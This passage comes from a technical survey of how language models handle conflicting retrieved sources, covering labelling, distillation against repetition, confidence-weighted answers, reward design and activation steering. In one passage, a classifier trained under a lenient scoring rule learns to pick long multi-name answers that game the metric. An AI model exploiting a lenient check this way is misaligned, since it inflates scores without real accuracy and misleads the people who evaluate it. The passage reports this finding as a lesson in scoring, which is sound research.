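Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, had a model check each retrieved fact and removed the ones it rejected. This helped no more than removing facts at random, even though the model was fairly good at telling true facts from false ones, because the deletions also removed the link between the question and its answer. Marking each fact with the model's confidence instead lowered the score by 1 to 4 points. Low confidence can mean that a fact is false or that the model has never come across it.

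Instead of deleting documents, a developer can label each one with an opening line such as "Encyclopedia A, 2020 edition". The model then matches frequencies within each label, so it could learn 4,000 for A and 14,000 for B. Labels could also help with framing, because they connect "uprooted" to the encyclopedia that uses it, which a model needs in order to attribute the word.

Users rarely name a source when they ask a question. Without a source label, the model blends the versions. A developer can prevent this by adding a default label, but the developer then decides whose version most people see. The prompt experiments suggest that a label should include the date a text stopped applying as well as its publication date.

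The implicit meta-learning experiment gives some support for using labels, since its models absorbed more from sources whose tag had been reliable. Schuster and colleagues also cite two related methods from 2024. Pan and others trained models to consider source credibility as they write, and Shaier and others trained models to cite a source for every possible answer.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

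Schuster and colleagues also retrained Gemma-3-4B to resist repetition. They used a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The retrained model learns to give the same answer with repetition that the original model gives without it.

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts. The first prompt has two contradictory tables, each with a named source. The second is the same, except that one table appears twice.
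2. The original model, with its weights frozen, reads the prompt without repetition and gives a probability to each of the two answers.
3. A copy of the model with a small set of trainable weights reads both prompts.
4. Training adjusts those weights to bring both of the copy's answers closer to the original model's answer.
5. For a final 200 steps, the copy trains only on prompts without repetition, to restore the original source preferences.

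The loss in step 4 has two parts. Let *T* be the original model's probabilities without repetition, *S*₁ the trained model's probabilities without repetition, and *S*₂ its probabilities with repetition. The loss is

0.2 × *D*(*T* ‖ *S*₁) + 0.8 × *D*(*T* ‖ *S*₂),

where *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. (The paper's appendix prints the first weight as 200 instead of 0.2. This must be a mistake, because the second weight would then be −199 and training would reward the model for being swayed.)

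Suppose the original model gives the answer 4,000 a probability of 0.70. The trained model gives it 0.68 without repetition, but only 0.40 when the table with 14,000 appears twice. The two divergences are 0.001 and 0.184, and the loss is 0.147. Nearly all of the loss comes from the case with the repeated table, so training mostly corrects the model's answer there.

The training data used only 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

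| Test | Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against no source | Preference for government without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | Effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government against social media | Preference for government without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |

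The effect of repetition fell by nearly four-fifths in both tests, even though the model had never trained on these kinds of sources. Training was less successful at preserving the model's original preferences. One fell by more than a quarter and the other nearly tripled, although the first part of the loss was meant to keep them stable. The trained model also had a prompt telling it to assess the sources' credibility, so the improvement can't all be attributed to training.

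The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model that read tables and had to choose between two answers. The repeated tables were also identical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would protect a model against ten paraphrases of one web page.

A more basic problem is that the method teaches a model to disregard any second table, whether or not it is a copy of the first. After training, two accounts with separate tables had an effect closer to that of two accounts sharing one table. That is right if one account was copied from the other, but not if each was based on separate research. A better method might include prompts that describe the second source as independent, with a target that moves towards the version that source supports.

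The method doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right, so it could in principle work on differences in framing. The original model would get one passage with "uprooted" and one with "relocated", and the trained model would get five copies of the first and one of the second. Training would then move the trained model's choice of verb toward the original model's. This training would also preserve any slant the original model had when it got one copy of each.

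### Keeping both answers

Pham and Tran argue that a system shouldn't settle in advance whether to trust the retrieved text or the model's own knowledge. They give an answer 1 point if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model declines to answer. If a share π of the retrieved texts are right, any fixed rule has an average score of

π × (score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong texts).

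GRACE is a benchmark of questions about facts from Wikidata. Each question comes with four sets of facts: one with the right answer, one without it, one with a wrong answer in its place, and one with both. On GRACE, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with an ordinary prompt scored 70.5 out of 100 on right texts and −63.9 on wrong ones. With Astute RAG, a method that relies more on the model's own knowledge, it scored 40.1 and −8.4. If these scores are weighted by the share of right and wrong texts, the ordinary prompt is better only when more than about 65% of the texts are right. A developer choosing between the two therefore needs to estimate how reliable the texts are.

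One system starts by asking the model six times what it knows about the question. A claim that appears in all six answers is more likely to be true than one that appears only once. A small trained network uses this and other signals to decide whether to introduce each claim with "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then writes an answer that uses different wording for claims from the retrieved text and claims from its own knowledge.

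In one example, the question was which award John Steinbeck received, and the altered text gave the Alabama Hall of Fame. With the ordinary prompt, the model repeated this. The response in two voices attributed the Alabama Hall of Fame answer to the provided information and added, "As far as I know, John Steinbeck received the Nobel Prize in Literature".

When a task needs one answer, a classifier estimates the probability *P* that each candidate is right. The classifier was trained on data in which a quarter of the texts were right, so the system adjusts its estimate for any answer that comes from the retrieved text:

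logit *P′* = logit *P* + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The system gives the likeliest answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines. Suppose a retrieved page gives 14,000 villagers and the classifier puts the probability of that figure at 0.40. If the operator believes that half of the pages are right, the formula triples the odds and the probability rises to 0.67, so the system can answer 14,000. If the operator believes that only a tenth are right, it falls to 0.18.

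On GRACE, with π set to 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best of the other methods. When the retrieved text was wrong, the share of answers that were wrong and gave no warning of a conflict was also lower than with the ordinary prompt, falling from 69.2% to 11.1% for Qwen and from 26.4% to 14.1% for Llama.

The system also raised false alarms. With Qwen, it reported a conflict in 76.9% of cases where the text was wrong and in 12.7% of cases where the text was right. If one text in ten were wrong, only about 40% of its warnings would be about a text that was wrong.

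GRACE was the researchers' development data, and results elsewhere were mixed:

- On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the ordinary prompt 11.4.
- On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama scored −29.1. A method that ignored the documents altogether scored −9.5, mostly by declining to answer.
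- On questions about organizations, such as who runs or owns a company, the system with Qwen lost 16.1 points when the text was right. Pham and Tran warn that the model's knowledge of such facts can be out of date.

The formula also needs a value for π, which the researchers could work out in their experiments because they knew how many texts they had altered. For real use, they suggest 0.25 for unverified sources, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. Each value is a judgement about a whole collection, so it can't be used to tell which of two encyclopedias made a mistake in one entry.

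For rival versions, a bigger limitation is that the two voices stand for the retrieved text and the model's knowledge. If the search returns both 4,000 and 14,000, both figures belong to the same voice. When GRACE's facts included a right answer and a wrong one, the system reported a conflict in only 38.8% of cases with Qwen and 30.5% with Llama. An answer about the dam would need a separate voice for each source. That format might suit differences in framing, since a model can report that one encyclopedia uses "uprooted" and another "relocated" without deciding between them. The formula wouldn't help with framing, because neither verb has a probability of being right.

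### What reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads a model to abandon a familiar rule when evidence contradicts it. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles, such as opening a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works.

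A failed key is therefore ambiguous. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^*k*).

Switching to the hammer is the better bet once this passes about 0.44. The next table is for ν = 0.05.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Choice of hammer before reinforcement learning | Choice of hammer after |
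|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The models first learned from games in which a program switched from the key to the hammer with a probability equal to the chance that the lock had changed, and they closely matched its switching rate. Reinforcement learning then made them choose the better tool more often, keeping the key after one failure and switching after two, but their choices no longer reflected how uncertain the evidence was.

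The same thing could happen with the dam. Suppose the evidence gives 4,000 a 64% chance of being right, and a model earns one point for naming the right figure. If it always says 4,000, it earns 0.64 points on average. If it says 4,000 64% of the time and the other figure 36% of the time, it averages 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54. Rewarding only right answers therefore trains the model to state 4,000 flatly and never mention the dispute.

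Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. The training method in this study compares attempts at the same problem within a group. If all of them fail, the group teaches nothing. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added this up over all the groups in a run, counting only attempts that succeeded by switching to the hammer. The total predicted well which runs would learn to switch. The chance of learning was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. Most runs learned to switch either for every kind of obstacle or for none. When switching was very rare in the original training games, no run learned it on the standard budget, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. With four to eight times the budget,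 15 of 20 runs learned it.

If a model wrote a fair account of a dispute once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts would have about a 0.8% chance of containing one, and it would take about 4,400 groups to get 35 successful ones. At one in 100, it would take about 450 groups. The threshold of 35 comes from the puzzle world, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. Fair accounts need not be scarce, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already described debates neutrally about a third of the time in the test that sorted search results by kind of conflict. For rarer skills, such as attributing a loaded verb, a developer could first train the model on written examples.

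The largest models in this study had 85 million parameters. Their evidence came from their own failed actions, and they never had to compare documents or report a disagreement.

### What the reward would have to penalise

A reward for reporting disputes could easily produce a model that reports them all the time. Suppose the model gains *b* points for reporting a real dispute and loses *h* points for inventing one. If it assigns probability *p* to a dispute being real, reporting it raises the model's expected score when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* is above *h*/(*b* + *h*). If *h* is zero, the threshold is zero and the model should report a dispute on every question. If *b* and *h* are equal, it should report a dispute only when *p* is above one half.

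For questions of fact, the developer could ask the model for the probability that a claim is true and apply the Brier score. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong). Pham and Tran used a variant to set how confidently their system worded each claim. The table gives the average penalty for three statements about the dam.

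| Stated probability of 4,000 | Evidence gives it 64% | Evidence makes it almost certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 64% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In each column, the statement that matches the evidence gets the lowest penalty. A model that always answered "it could be either" would score badly whenever the evidence was clear, so this method discourages routine hedging and false balance as well as overconfidence. It only works for questions whose answers the developer knows, and it can't evaluate a model's choice of verb.

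A complete reward would also have to penalise faults that a probability can't capture, such as not saying who holds a position or repeating one side's loaded word in the model's own voice. The test proposed earlier scores answers for these faults, and its three cases could also be used for training.

The scoring also has to be strict, as Pham and Tran discovered by accident. Their first scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the right name, and they used the same rule to train the classifier that picks answers. The classifier learned to pick long answers that listed several names. Under a strict rule, the system's score with Qwen fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of other methods changed by only a few points. A reward that checked for "4,000" anywhere in an answer would also accept "4,000, 14,000 or possibly more". ConflictScore can have the opposite problem, because it gives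 its best score to an answer that leaves out the disputed claim.

### Steering activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it answers, without retraining it. Several groups have used this to make models rely more on the text in the prompt or more on what they learned in training.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had assumed that some heads promote remembered facts and others promote facts from the prompt. In the small model Gemma-2b, Li and colleagues identified the four heads that most favoured memory when a single sentence contradicted it. Two of these had the opposite effect when the contradiction filled a coherent paragraph. Even when switching off individual heads helped, switching off more heads together could work less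 well than switching off fewer.

One method steers a model towards either its own knowledge or the prompt by running it twice. Four examples are enough to find a handful of attention heads that consistently push in the desired direction. The first run saves the output of those heads, and the second adds scaled versions of it back in. When a false paragraph contradicted Gemma-2b's knowledge, the model gave the true answer 0.2% of the time without the method and 73.4% with it. When the method was used to steer three models towards the prompt instead, the average share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 35–45% to about 66%.

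The researchers defined success in opposite ways for these two results. They treated the prompt as misleading in the first set of tests and as the desired answer in the second, so someone had to decide whether to trust the prompt before the steering began.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a simpler control in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded a model's activations for questions alone, then for the same questions after a passage with a different answer. They subtracted the second average from the first at the layer where the two differed most, which gave a direction *v*. While the model reads a new prompt, they replace the activation *h* at the prompt's last token with

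*h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards its own knowledge, and a negative one pushes it towards the prompt. On one data set, steering Gemma-2-9B towards its own knowledge raised the share of answers that relied on it from 32.8% to 80.9%. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the prompt had a smaller effect, a rise from 49.4% to 55.5%.

The direction also worked on tasks it wasn't derived from, including questions about retrieved documents and long conversations. Llama's score on RGB, a retrieval test, rose from 62% to 82%. But the documents in RGB are deliberately false, and models score higher by following them, which GRACE counts as an error.

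Steering lowers accuracy even when there is no conflict. On questions the models always answered correctly without steering, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% when they were steered towards memory, and to between 86% and 92% when they were steered towards the prompt. At intermediate settings, some answers were mixed or hesitant. This hesitation comes from the value of α rather than from weak evidence, though it may look like an honest report of a dispute.

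Choosing the setting automatically is difficult. AdaCAD, an existing method that adjusts a model's output probabilities instead of its activations, compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text and gives the text more weight the more they differ. Pham and Tran point out that the size of a disagreement is the same whichever side is right. When the text was false, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 if Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was not. On 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly by itself, a false text led to wrong answers 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% with AdaCAD. When the text was right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested with Llama.

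These controls help little when two encyclopedias in the prompt disagree. Both 4,000 and 14,000 are then part of the context, so pushing the model towards context favours neither. Pushing it towards memory favours whichever figure it learned better in training, which may only be the one with more copies in the training data. The steering method tested with ContextConflict acts between passages, but it evens out how much the model uses each one and doesn't account for which source copied the other.
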